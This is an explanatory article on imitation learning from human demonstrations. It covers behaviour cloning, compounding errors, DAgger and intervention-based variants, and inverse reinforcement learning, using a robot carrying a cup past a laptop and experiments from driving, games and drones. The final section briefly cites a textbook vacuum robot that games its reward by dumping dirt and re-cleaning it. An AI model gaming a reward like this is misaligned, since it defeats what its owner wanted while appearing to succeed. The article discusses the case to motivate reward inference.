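# Inverse reinforcement learning as the next step after imitation learning from human demonstrations

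## What does it mean to infer a reward from demonstrations?

In imitation learning, a robot or software agent learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. The expert is usually a person but sometimes another program. Developers use imitation learning when a task is easier to show than to write down. Driving is the standard example. In the encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2017) list what a driver has to trade off (speed, following distance, lane preference, how often to change lanes, and distance from the curb) and note that engineers often put a lot of work into adjusting such trade-offs before the machine does what they intended.

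Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe two main ways to use the recordings. In behaviour cloning (BC), the robot learns directly which action goes with which situation. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), it first learns a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation or action, and then works out how to act to collect a high total. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) presents this as the difference between asking how an expert solves a task and asking why. However, a reward function can account for the expert's behaviour even if the expert has no such numbers in mind.

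### A cup, a laptop and three routes

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full cup from a counter to a desk, and an open laptop is on the way. Three routes lead to the desk. Before the robot tries the task, a person guides the arm through it ten times.

| Route | Steps | Steps beside the laptop | Times the person took it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 1 |

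A *state* is a description of everything that bears on what happens next: here, where the cup is and where the laptop stands. An *action* is what the robot does in one step. At the counter it has three actions, to set off along A, B or C. After that it has only one, to move on to the next point of the route. (A real arm could turn back or wander off. The example leaves that out, so the only decision is the one at the counter.)

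The *dynamics* determine how the next state depends on the current state and the action. In the example, a move always brings the cup to the next point. On real hardware, a gripper can slip or a motor can stop short, so the general definition gives a probability for each possible next state. A *policy* assigns to every state an action or a probability for each action. Part of a policy might be "at the counter, take B" or "at the counter, take B with probability 0.8 and A or C with probability 0.1 each".

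The *horizon*, written T, is the number of steps in one attempt at the task. Much of the theory assumes a fixed T, but the three routes differ in length. To make them equal, we can set T to 8 and let the cup stand on the desk, without penalty, for any remaining steps.

A *demonstration* is a recording of the expert doing the task, usually a list of states with the action the expert took in each. The ten demonstrations contain 60 such pairs (eight times 6, plus 4, plus 8), but only the ten pairs at the counter record a choice. Some recordings, such as ordinary video, show the states without the actions, so the learner has to work out which actions would produce the motion.

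The remaining part is the *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state or action. The robot tries to maximize the total over an attempt. A cost is a negative reward. The cup example needs two costs, c for every step and an extra d for every step beside the laptop. Route A then has a total reward of −(4c + 2d), route B has −6c and route C has −8c. States, actions, dynamics and reward together form a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

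*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar task, in which a Franka robot arm delivers a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person, both in simulation and on the physical robot. The state is a list of 19 numbers for the positions and rotations of the gripper, the objects and the person. The simulated experiments use preferences built from five features: distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the orientation of the mug. A user can favour, disfavour or ignore each feature, which gives 242 different preferences, not counting the case where all five are ignored. Even this fairly simple laboratory task has more numbers to find than the two in the cup example.

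### Reward given, policy sought, and the reverse

In reinforcement learning (RL) the developer supplies the reward function, and the robot looks for a policy with a high total by trial and error. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, write the performance of a policy π as

J(π) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_T, a_T) ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward function, and E is the average over the randomness in the dynamics and the policy. Suppose a developer sets c = 1 and d = 3. Route A totals −10, B totals −6 and C totals −8, so the best policy takes B. With c = 1 and d = 0.5, the totals are −5, −6 and −8, and the best policy takes A. Once the developer has fixed c and d, the best policy can be found by calculation or practice, so the hard part is choosing them.

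In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) addressed the reverse problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

- Given: the states, the actions and the dynamics, together with the expert's behaviour, either as a complete policy or as a finite set of demonstrations.
- Find: a reward function r under which that behaviour is optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher J.

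(The name does double duty. As Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, IRL is both this problem and the class of methods for solving it.)

When the complete policy is available and the number of states is finite, there is an exact test for whether a given reward qualifies. Alexander (2018), in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, explains it for rewards that depend on the state alone. Put the rewards of all the states in a column R. Let P be the table of transition probabilities when the robot takes the expert's action in every state, and Pₐ the table when it takes some other action a. Let γ be a discount factor, a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and I the identity matrix. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

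(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every entry. The block (I − γP)⁻¹R is the discounted reward that lies ahead of each state if the robot carries on as the expert would. Multiplying it by P − Pₐ compares the places where the expert's action leads with the places where a leads. So the inequality holds when no single departure from the expert's policy would land the robot somewhere better.

A reward of zero everywhere passes this test for any policy, because it makes all policies equally good. Many less trivial rewards also pass. Ng and Russell considered this ambiguity a key issue, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* offers heuristics for choosing among the rewards, such as preferring one that distinguishes the expert's policy as much as possible from the alternatives.

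The strict definition has the opposite problem in the cup example, where it excludes every reward except the zero reward. The person took all three routes, so if all ten demonstrations have to be optimal, A, B and C must tie. B and C tie only if there is no penalty for a step, and A then ties with them only if there is also no penalty for being near the laptop.

People are not that consistent, so a usable method has to allow for inconsistency. Methods usually do this by assuming that the expert takes better actions more often, rather than always taking the best one. An assumption like this, which links a person's reward to their actions, is called a behavioural model. Hwang and colleagues, for instance, assume that the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Under a rule like that, the stray A and the stray C are no longer contradictions and can be used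 as evidence about how large c and d are.

How to judge an inferred reward depends on what someone wants it for. Ng and Russell had two uses in mind, teaching a machine skilled behaviour and finding out what reward a natural system is pursuing. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) judges the first by the distance between the expert's trajectories and those of the policy that the recovered reward produces, and the second by the error in the reward's parameters. A household that wants its cups delivered the way the person delivers them needs only matching trajectories. Someone who wants to know how much the person minds the laptop needs the right value of d, which is a much harder requirement. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, calls correctly identifying a teacher's reward ill-posed, because infinitely many reward functions generally lead to the same behaviour.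 One common definition of success therefore requires only that the robot earn as much as the teacher under the teacher's reward, even if nobody can say what that reward is.

### What the robot keeps from the ten recordings

Behaviour cloning treats the 60 state-action pairs as labelled examples for supervised learning, like the labelled photographs used to train an image classifier. The developer chooses a type of model and a measure of how far its predicted actions are from the expert's, then adjusts the model until that measure is small. At the counter, the fitted policy outputs "take B" or, if it gives probabilities, something like 80% for B and 10% each for A and C. Nothing in the policy has to represent the penalty for taking a step or for passing the laptop.

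IRL uses the same recordings to estimate those two penalties. If somebody takes the laptop away, the cloned policy still sends the cup along B, but a robot with a positive value for c can recalculate the rewards as −4c, −6c and −8c and take A. In principle, a cloned policy could also respond to the change if the laptop's position is among its inputs. But the laptop stood in the same place in all ten recordings, so the policy can't learn that response from them.

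Gammelli and colleagues make the same comparison with a robot that learns to drive quickly across a city. It might learn by cloning to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at intersections the expert never visited. With IRL, it might instead learn to prefer roads with higher speed limits or fewer stop signs, which it can look for anywhere.

Some of this advantage comes from outside the demonstrations, though, because somebody decided beforehand that the reward would depend only on steps and nearness to the laptop. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) explicitly assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so only the weights have to be learned. Without a list of features, the same motion can be explained in many ways. Hwang and colleagues describe a demonstration from which a robot could conclude that it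 should avoid the laptop, stay close to the person, do both, or simply move in curves. If the person with the cup preferred B for the view from the window, a robot that can adjust only c and d will still estimate a value for nearness to the laptop.

### What the learner may use

Every method gives the robot a policy, and the natural measure of that policy is what Swamy and colleagues call the imitation gap, J(expert) − J(learner). But J depends on the expert's reward, which the learner never observes. How the learner can close the gap depends on what it has access to besides the recordings. Swamy and colleagues sort methods into three settings by whether the learner can act in the environment and whether it can ask the expert questions. Chi (2023) arrives at the same three in the lecture notes *Imitation learning*.

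| The learner has | Method | With the cup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recordings only | Behaviour cloning | The robot fits a policy to the ten recordings and does not move until it has finished |
| Recordings and its own trials | IRL | The robot also carries the cup itself and compares where it goes with where the person went |
| Recordings, its own trials and an expert who answers queries | DAgger | The robot carries the cup, and the person names the right action for each state it reaches |

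Behaviour cloning has the fewest requirements. The developer needs neither the dynamics nor a reward, and training takes little computation. Its known weakness is that errors compound, because small mistakes lead the robot into unfamiliar states where it makes more mistakes. The standard fix is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in which the expert labels the states the learner reaches and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far.

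IRL needs trials for a different reason. A reward function does not specify how the robot should move, so after inferring one, the robot still has to find a policy that earns a high reward. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) identifies this online practice as a requirement that behaviour cloning does not have. In a simulator, the practice may take little time or money. On a physical arm with a full cup and an open laptop, it can be slow and expensive, and Gammelli and colleagues add that exploring near people can be unsafe.

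As the table shows, IRL requires less of the expert than DAgger's corrections do, since nobody has to stand by and answer queries. The robot instead has to spend time acting to find out which behaviour does well under the inferred reward.

"Its own trials" can also mean planning by calculation instead of practicing on hardware. In Chi's version of the middle setting, the learner knows the transition probabilities, so it can plan without ever touching the cup. Ng and Russell also take the transition tables as known in their test.

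Bagnell prefers an older name for much the same problem, *inverse optimal control*. Optimal control means calculating the best actions for a system whose dynamics are known, whereas in reinforcement learning the dynamics are unknown. Researchers who infer a reward typically take the dynamics as known, so Bagnell argues that they are inverting optimal control and that the name "inverse reinforcement learning" is somewhat misleading. He traces the question back to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether, for a given linear controller, there is a cost function that makes it optimal. A cost is just a reward with the sign reversed. Kalman started from a controller already written as a formula. The machine-learning work that began with Ng and Russell extended the question to any problem that fits a Markov decision process, and it can work from example demonstrations, which are all that a human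 demonstrator has to offer.

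## Where does copying fail, and what do expert corrections repair?

As a formula, the supervised learning problem in behaviour cloning looks like this in the imitation learning chapter of the Stanford notes *Principles of Robot Autonomy*:

π̂ = arg min_π Σ L(π(s), π*(s))

The sum runs over every state s in the recordings, where π*(s) is the action the expert took and π(s) is the action the learner would take. L is the loss, a number that grows with the difference between the two actions, and "arg min" means the policy with the smallest sum. L might be the squared difference for a steering angle, or the 0–1 loss for a choice among routes, which is 0 if the two actions match and 1 if they don't.

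A low loss means that the learner agrees with the expert in the states the expert visited, but the learner's own actions determine which states it visits. If a cloned driver steers slightly wrong, its view of the road is different from then on, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph still gets the same next photograph.

### ALVINN and the missing recoveries

In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, built a small neural network called ALVINN to steer a converted Chevy van. His paper *ALVINN* describes how he trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each labelled with the direction that would bring the van back to the road's centre. The network used a coarse camera image and readings from a laser range finder to choose among 45 directions. The van drove at half a metre per second along a 400-metre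 path through a wooded part of the campus.

That version did not copy a human driver. Pomerleau wanted the next one to learn from real images while a person drove, but he foresaw that examples of accurate driving wouldn't be enough. The network would also need to see how to return to the centre of the road after a mistake.

A good driver stays near the centre of the road, so the recordings contain almost no examples of steering back to it. The later *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how Pomerleau created these examples artificially. For each camera image, software produced 14 more, seven shifted to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, so that the van appeared to be off-centre. The software also adjusted the driver's steering direction to suit each shift.

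A second problem was that training on a long straight stretch could make the network lose its ability to take curves. To prevent this, Pomerleau kept a pool of 200 images and swapped in 15 at a time, replacing the ten that the network handled best and five others at random. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on parts of the road not covered in training.

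This fix depends on geometry, which lets a programmer work out what a camera would have seen from a metre further left and roughly how to steer back. It is much harder to do the same for a gripper that has half lost its hold on a full cup.

### How a small error rate becomes a large cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010) quantify the problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean the car is off the road. Let ε be the average probability, over the states the expert visits, that the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert's. The worst case then follows in three steps.

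1. Until its first mistake, the learner has done what the expert would do, so it is in familiar states. The probability that the first mistake comes at a particular step is therefore at most the error rate for that step, which averages ε.
2. After the mistake, the learner may be in states that the recordings don't contain. Training put no limit on its errors there, so in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. That is at most T in total.
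3. A first mistake at a typical step therefore adds at most εT to the expected cost. There are T steps at which it could happen, which gives T × εT = T²ε.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε = 0.1 if errors had no effect on later states, as in ordinary supervised learning. The bound for cloning is 10, a hundred times as much. Doubling the length of the task doubles the first figure and quadruples the second.

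The course slides *Interactive Imitation Learning* give an example in which the loss is this large. From the starting state, the expert always moves to a second state and receives a reward of 1 at every step afterwards. The expert never enters a third state, which gives no reward. Suppose the cloned policy goes to the third state in a tenth of its attempts and stays there, but otherwise copies the expert. With a discount factor of 0.99, which makes about the first hundred steps count, the starting state has a hundredth of the weight in the expert's data. The measured error rate is therefore 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but the policy loses a tenth of the expert's total reward, or 9.9 out of 99.

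Not every task is like this. Bagnell suggests reading T as the length of time over which one mistake can keep doing damage, which may be far shorter than the task. Newer theory also revises the quadratic relationship. The bound is also smaller when the model fits the expert extremely well. With ε = 0.00001, T²ε falls to 0.1.

### The DAgger loop

If T is small, a simple remedy is to train a separate policy for each step, which Bagnell describes with the driving example. The first policy trains on the teacher's recordings. That policy then drives the first step, the teacher takes over for the second, and a second policy trains on what the teacher does there. The process continues until each step has its own policy. Every policy therefore trains on the kind of states it will encounter, including those that earlier mistakes lead to. But a long drive would need thousands of policies, trained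 one after another.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, got a similar effect with DAgger, an algorithm that repeatedly retrains a single policy.

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, form the mixture πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ. At each step, the expert has control with probability βᵢ and the learner has control otherwise.
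3. Run this mixture for one or more attempts of T steps.
4. For every state that comes up, record the action the expert would choose there, no matter who was in control.
5. Add the new pairs to D and keep all the old ones.
6. Train the next policy, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on the whole of D by supervised learning.
7. After N rounds, return the policy that does best on validation data.

The first round usually has β₁ = 1, so the expert chooses every action and the result is a behaviour-cloned policy. After that, β can halve every round or drop straight to 0, since the theory requires only that its average over the rounds tends to 0. A gradual decline can be useful because the first learned policies make many mistakes and, without the expert's help, may fill the dataset with states that a better policy would never reach.

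A real arm carrying the cup from the earlier example might drift ten centimetres towards the laptop on its first attempt, which never happened in the ten recordings. The person would then label that state with a movement back towards the route. The next policy would train on this pair and the original demonstrations, so it would have examples of both the recovery and the normal path.

### Recoverability and the DAgger bound

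How much this helps depends on how much damage one wrong action can do. The task's recoverability, u, is the largest rise in total cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A small u means mistakes are easy to repair.

Suppose the learner controls the first part of an attempt and the expert finishes it. If the expert takes over at the start, the cost is the expert's own. Moving the handover one step later gives the learner one more action, which matters only if the learner chooses differently from the expert. That happens with average probability ε and adds at most u to the cost. After T such moves, the learner controls the whole attempt, and the extra cost is at most uTε.

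With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 2, that comes to 0.2, compared with 10 for cloning. The 0.2 isn't a forecast for a particular robot, because DAgger's full guarantee has a further term that doesn't grow with T, and it requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. But the growth still differs, since doubling the task length would double DAgger's figure and quadruple cloning's.

The comparison overstates DAgger's advantage, partly because it assumes a small u. If the arm drops the cup on the laptop, no expert can undo it, and u may be as large as T, which makes the bound T²ε again. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this worst case but argue that u is small in many problems because the expert can get back on course within a few steps.

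The two bounds also define ε differently. For cloning, it is the error on the expert's states. For DAgger, it is the best available policy's error on the states from all the rounds, which include unusual positions that call for unusual manoeuvres. A model that gets 99.9% of the expert's normal actions right may do considerably worse in those positions.

The guarantee comes from the theory of online learning, in which a learner chooses a policy, sees how badly it does, and tries again in the next round. Its *regret* is how much worse it does on average than the single best policy in hindsight. A no-regret method is one whose regret shrinks to zero as the rounds go on. Retraining on all the data so far is a no-regret method if the loss is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with one lowest point). So at least one of DAgger's policies must do nearly as well on the states it reaches as the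 best fixed policy does on the whole collection. Bagnell notes that the formal results cover learners such as linear predictors and kernel machines, although DAgger often works well outside those conditions.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a person used a joystick to steer a kart around a floating track, where it could fall off at any point. The learner was a linear formula that turned a shrunken screen image into a steering command five times a second. Each of the 20 training rounds added one lap of data, about 1,000 examples.

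The cloned policy didn't improve as the person recorded more laps, since the laps were all alike and contained few recoveries. Bagnell puts its failures at three or four per lap. After 15 rounds, the DAgger policy never fell off. The policy trained with SMILe, an earlier iterative method that mixes policies at random, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. Bagnell also reports that the linear formula was adequate for the task and that its error on held-out examples was close to its training error, so neither a weak model nor overfitting explains the cloned policy's failures.

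For Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The planner always jumps well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings don't show how to escape when stuck against one, and the cloned Mario often got stuck there. With DAgger, Mario got stuck in the early rounds, the planner labelled those states, and later policies escaped. The best version halved the planner's share of control (β) each round and covered about 3,030 units per stage, where a complete stage is 4,200 to 4,300. Handing over full control to the learned policy after the first round gave only slightly less, at 2,980.

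In the handwriting task, a program reads a word letter by letter and uses each guess to help read the next letter. Treating each letter separately gave 82% accuracy. Training with the correct previous letter, the equivalent of cloning, gave 83.6%, and DAgger gave 85.5%. The gain is small, which makes sense because only a small part of the input depends on the program's earlier guesses.

These experiments are good evidence that the lack of recovery examples held cloning back. They are weaker evidence about working with human experts, because two of the three experts were a program and a set of correct answers, which aren't subject to fatigue or lapses in judgment. The third was a person steering a kart in a game.

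### What labelling asks of a person

In DAgger's fourth step, a person has to name the right action for a machine that is doing something else. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) did this in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, when they taught a 420-gram drone to fly between trees using one cheap camera. Their pilot ran into three difficulties.

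- The drone ignored the joystick while the learner was flying, so the pilot couldn't feel how hard a turn was. The pilot tended to turn too much, and the learner could pick up the exaggeration. The team added a line to the camera picture to show roughly where the command would take the drone.
- The pilot had to react to what the drone did, which made the labels late. The team replayed the video at a third of its speed and collected labels from the replay.
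- DAgger needs labels for whatever states the learner reaches, including those just before a crash. For safety, the pilot could take over or force a landing, so the data left out the most dangerous states.

With those changes, after three rounds of an indoor test with artificial trees, the pilot no longer had to intervene. Outdoors, the drone avoided more than 680 trees over more than 3 kilometres, at up to 1.5 metres per second. Cloning alone had the usual gap in its training data, because human pilots turn away from trees early and so never demonstrate the hard turn a drone needs when a tree is right in front of it.

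*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) reports a case where corrections worked less well than further demonstrations. Ten Berkeley students taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. The researchers then compared two ways of adding 40 more: further demonstrations, or DAgger-style corrections that the student entered with a mouse while watching the robot's attempts at half speed. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained with corrections about 40%.

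To find out why, Laskey and colleagues had five of the students demonstrate the task and then label their own demonstrations through the correction screen. A student with a consistent way of doing the task should have given the same answers both times. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for forward and backward movement, so the students weren't reliably labelling what they would do.

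This pilot study used one labelling screen and only two rounds of corrections, so it is weak evidence that corrections are worse in general. The same team's simulations suggest when corrections are worth collecting. On 100 random grid mazes with a perfect expert, DAgger clearly beat cloning when the learner was a simple linear model, but the two did equally well when the learner was a decision tree flexible enough to represent the expert's policy. That fits the arithmetic above, since there are few errors to compound once ε is close to zero. Robots today mostly use large neural networks, which are flexible, but whether they get ε close to zero depends on the task and the amount of data.

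### Taking over only when needed

People find it more natural to supervise as a driving instructor does, letting the learner drive and grabbing the wheel when necessary. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), short for "human-gated DAgger", uses this approach. The learner drives until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes control, brings the car back to a safe state and returns control. The algorithm adds only the actions from these recoveries to the dataset and otherwise works like DAgger.

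The person therefore always feels the effect of the labelled actions. In standard DAgger they may not, because control can switch between person and machine from one moment to the next, and the steering can feel as if it lags. In simulated driving, Kelly and colleagues saw DAgger become unstable in the later rounds, as the learner's share of control grew. They suspect the perceived lag made the labels worse, but they didn't test this directly.

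They also tried the three methods on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. All three started from the same cloned policy, trained on 10,000 labels, and then received further labels in batches of about 2,000. The counts below cover the first 5,000 samples from the test drives.

| Method | Collisions | Times off the road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
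| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

Judging by the reported rates, cloning and DAgger each covered only about a kilometre. The drop from six departures to one or none is in the direction the theory predicts, but one collision is too few to tell the methods apart. Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a reason for more tests, and they warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable if a person can't spot danger and react in time.

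HG-DAgger discards information about when the expert chose to leave the learner alone. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) use this information in a method called Expert Intervention Learning. If the expert doesn't step in, the method treats the learner's action as good enough. When the expert does step in, it treats the situation just before the intervention as bad and the recovery as nearly optimal. These judgments become constraints on a value function, the learner's estimate of how well things will go after a given action in a given state. The learner then chooses actions that this estimate rates as good enough.

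In tests on a real and a simulated driving task, the method learned to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute. That minute doesn't include the time the expert spent watching without taking control. Spencer and colleagues also acknowledge that learning a policy that is optimal everywhere would require asking the expert what to do in every situation, so they settle for one that rarely makes the expert intervene.

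Researchers still use interventions with much larger models. In *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) started from vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained on demonstrations, let the robot attempt four precise manipulation tasks while people intervened, and retrained on all the data. After a few rounds, the success rate reached 91%, higher than after a single round of supervised training.

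The corrections account for only part of that gain, because the method also selects which parts of the data to copy. Human recordings contain hesitations and detours, and operators often intervene only after the robot has gone wrong. Li and colleagues link similar-looking states from different recordings into a graph and search backwards from the successful endings to estimate how many steps remain from each state. They give more weight to short runs of actions that bring the robot closer to success, and none to those that take it further away. In 92 of 100 stretches where the researchers had marked the robot or operator as going astray, the estimate showed a clear loss of progress.

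Li and colleagues report steadier gains than with DAgger on precise assembly tasks. Their results support repeated rounds of human help, but also suggest that copying every correction equally loses some of the benefit. Other developers combine corrections with reinforcement learning.

### What corrections leave unsolved

All the human-taught versions need a person to watch while the robot practices. Slower replay makes labelling easier and interventions make it less frequent, but neither removes that need. A program can sometimes replace the person. *Interactive Imitation Learning* gives the example of an off-road racing car whose expert was a planner with expensive sensors, available only during training, while the learner had only cheap cameras. This works if engineers can already write a planner that does the task well, but for many household tasks they can't.

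Corrections also leave the purpose of the actions out of the data. Laskey and colleagues give the example of a racing car that reaches a fork between a paved road and a muddy track. If the learner takes the muddy track and then drives exactly as the expert would on mud, it disagrees with the expert at only one step, so its loss is low even though it loses the race. The 0–1 loss counts the wrong turn the same as a harmless difference on an empty straight. A squared loss measures how far apart the two actions are, but not how much the difference matters.

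Bagnell describes repairing this within the DAgger framework by replacing the label "the expert would do this" with an estimate of how costly it would be for the expert to recover from each possible action. The wrong turn at the fork would then count for far more than a wobble on the straight. But someone has to supply the cost function first, and people who can drive well or carry a cup past a laptop often can't write one down.

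## Why is reward inference proposed as the step after corrections?

Bagnell ends his discussion of DAgger by asking what to do when teachers can't articulate their own cost function. He proposes inferring it from their behavior, which is IRL. People who recommend this step make five claims for it, any one of which could be true without the others. The following sections test these claims against theory and robot experiments.

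### A shorter description that carries over to new problems

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) traces the first claim to Ng and Russell, who in 2000 called the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They described this as something the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes, so the claim began as an assumption rather than a finding.

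A reward can be much shorter to write down than a policy. Shkurti's *Learning Reward Functions* covers a 2008 project in which Brian Ziebart, Bagnell and two colleagues studied the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The city's road network had more than 300,000 segments and 900,000 possible moves between them. A policy written as a table would need a move for every segment, and a new table for each destination. The reward was a weighted sum of known features, as in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and used only 22, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. The researchers assumed that a driver's preferences don't depend on the destination, so they could fit one set of weights to 13,000 trips with different destinations and use it to plan trips to new ones.

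A small family of rewards also leaves fewer policies to consider. In the cup example, route C is longer than B and no further from the laptop, so C is never the best route as long as each step carries a penalty. A learner that considers only policies optimal for some c and d will never choose C, even if it has seen very few recordings. Behaviour cloning doesn't rule out C, so an unlucky sample could teach it to take that route.

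*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2017) gives a physical example of transfer in a four-legged robot, whose developers learned a cost for each footstep from an expert's choices. The cost depends on features of the terrain, so the robot can plan footsteps on ground the expert never crossed. Osa and colleagues warn that this is harder for manipulation tasks such as tying knots, which often need a more complicated reward than a weighted sum of features.

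Bagnell also gives a practical reason. Many outdoor robots already have a planner that searches for the lowest-cost path, but someone has to set the cost of crossing each patch of ground. On Crusher, an off-road vehicle that drove thousands of kilometres in field tests, the code that set these costs took more engineering effort than any other piece. Changing a sensor or the planner usually meant adjusting the costs again. If the robot can learn them from a person's driving, the rest of the system can stay as it is. Bagnell therefore advises learning costs wherever possible, and learning policies directly only when planning would take too much computation.

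### Recoveries without an expert on call

The second claim is that an IRL learner can find out how to recover from a mistake by trial and error, instead of asking the expert as a DAgger learner does. *Imitation Learning as Game-Solving* (Swamy, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, uses an example that also applies to the cup to explain why trial and error helps.

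Suppose two policies drift towards the laptop equally often. After a drift, one brings the cup straight back to the route, while the other keeps it beside the laptop for the rest of the attempt. The person never drifted, so the ten recordings contain nothing that distinguishes the policies, and behaviour cloning gives them the same score. When the robot runs them, it can detect the difference without any labels, because the second policy spends many steps beside the laptop, whereas the person spent only two there in all ten attempts.

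The robot still needs a way to tell which differences from the expert matter. Swamy and colleagues compare a car that slips into an unplanned lane change with one that slips into a crash. In their approach, the developer lists things the expert might care about, such as the distance to the nearest car, the distance from the centre of the lane and the speed. The learner then looks for a policy that does about as well as the expert under every reward that could be built from the list. Writing the list is much easier than writing the reward, because the developer doesn't have to decide how many inches of distance from the next car to give up to arrive five minutes earlier. If speed is on the list, the racing car that takes the muddy track would no longer be judged as having disagreed with the expert only once.

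The course slides *Interactive Imitation Learning* analyze DAgger and immediately afterward introduce a setting where the learner has old recordings and can run new trials but has no expert to query. They describe this setting as "more realistic maybe??".

### Demonstrations without recorded actions

Cloning and DAgger both need to know which action the expert took or would take. IRL can do without this if the reward depends only on the states. Barnes, in *Introduction to Imitation Learning*, gives the reason in one line of algebra. If the reward of a state x is a weighted sum of its features, r(x) = θ · φ(x), then the expected total for a policy π is

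J(π) = θ · μ(π)

where φ(x) is the list of features, θ the list of weights and μ(π) the average total of each feature over an attempt. The actions have dropped out.

For the cup, the two features are steps taken and steps beside the laptop. The person's ten attempts average 6 and 0.2, so their average reward is −(6c + 0.2d). Somebody could get both figures from a video of the person carrying the cup by hand, without recording any motor commands. The person's commands would be of little use to the robot anyway, because a human hand and a robot gripper don't have the same motors. The robot finds its own commands when it practises.

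The Pittsburgh taxi data came close to having no recorded actions, because a GPS receiver records where a taxi is but not what the driver does with the wheel and pedals. The researchers matched the positions to the road network and treated the road the taxi took next at each junction as the action. Recovering actions is harder when a robot has to work out a grip from a video of someone's fingers.

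The claim is limited because a recording that shows only positions may leave out details of the action that the person cares about, such as how hard to squeeze a paper cup.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

A cloned policy is trained to reproduce the person's actions, including the lapses. With a reward, a robot can aim for what the person was trying to achieve. Suppose again that c = 1 and d = 3. The person's attempts then average −6.6, because one of them passed the laptop and another took the long way round. A robot that plans with these costs takes B every time and gets −6, so it beats the person by the person's own standard. (A cloned policy that always takes the most frequent route would do just as well here, but only because the task has a single choice and the person usually chose well.)

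The calculation treats the stray A and the stray C as slips. If the person had usually taken A out of habit, the robot would have inferred a small d and kept the habit. According to the 2018 article in The Gradient, Ng and Russell called imperfect behaviour an important problem for further research.

Much of the research aims only for performance close to the expert's, including *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and a 2023 paper by Swamy and colleagues. The reading list for *Imitation Learning for Robotics*, a 2024 University of Toronto course, includes two papers with the more ambitious goal of outperforming the demonstrator, one on "better-than-demonstrator" imitation and another on going beyond suboptimal demonstrations using observations alone.

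The article in The Gradient also expresses hope for policies that exceed human ability, and it discusses tasks that people can't demonstrate at all. Most people can tell whether a simulated figure is running properly, but hardly anyone could control its joints by hand to make it run. For such tasks, people can judge the behavior instead of demonstrating it, and the robot can learn a reward from their judgments.

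### Serving a goal where nobody has shown what to do

The fifth claim explains why IRL interests researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. A hand-written reward can go wrong in ways its author didn't foresee. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook describes a vacuum robot that earns a reward for each bit of dirt it cleans up. The best policy under that reward is to keep dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. The owner wanted a clean floor, which anyone could have guessed from watching the owner sweep.

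A machine that had learned the goal could also apply it in situations that no demonstration covers. Suppose the person carries the cup around the laptop because spilled coffee would ruin the laptop. A household robot that had learned this reason could also keep a dripping watering can away from the printer, even if nobody had shown it a watering can. If the robot had learned only a penalty for steps beside the laptop, that penalty would not keep the can away from the printer.

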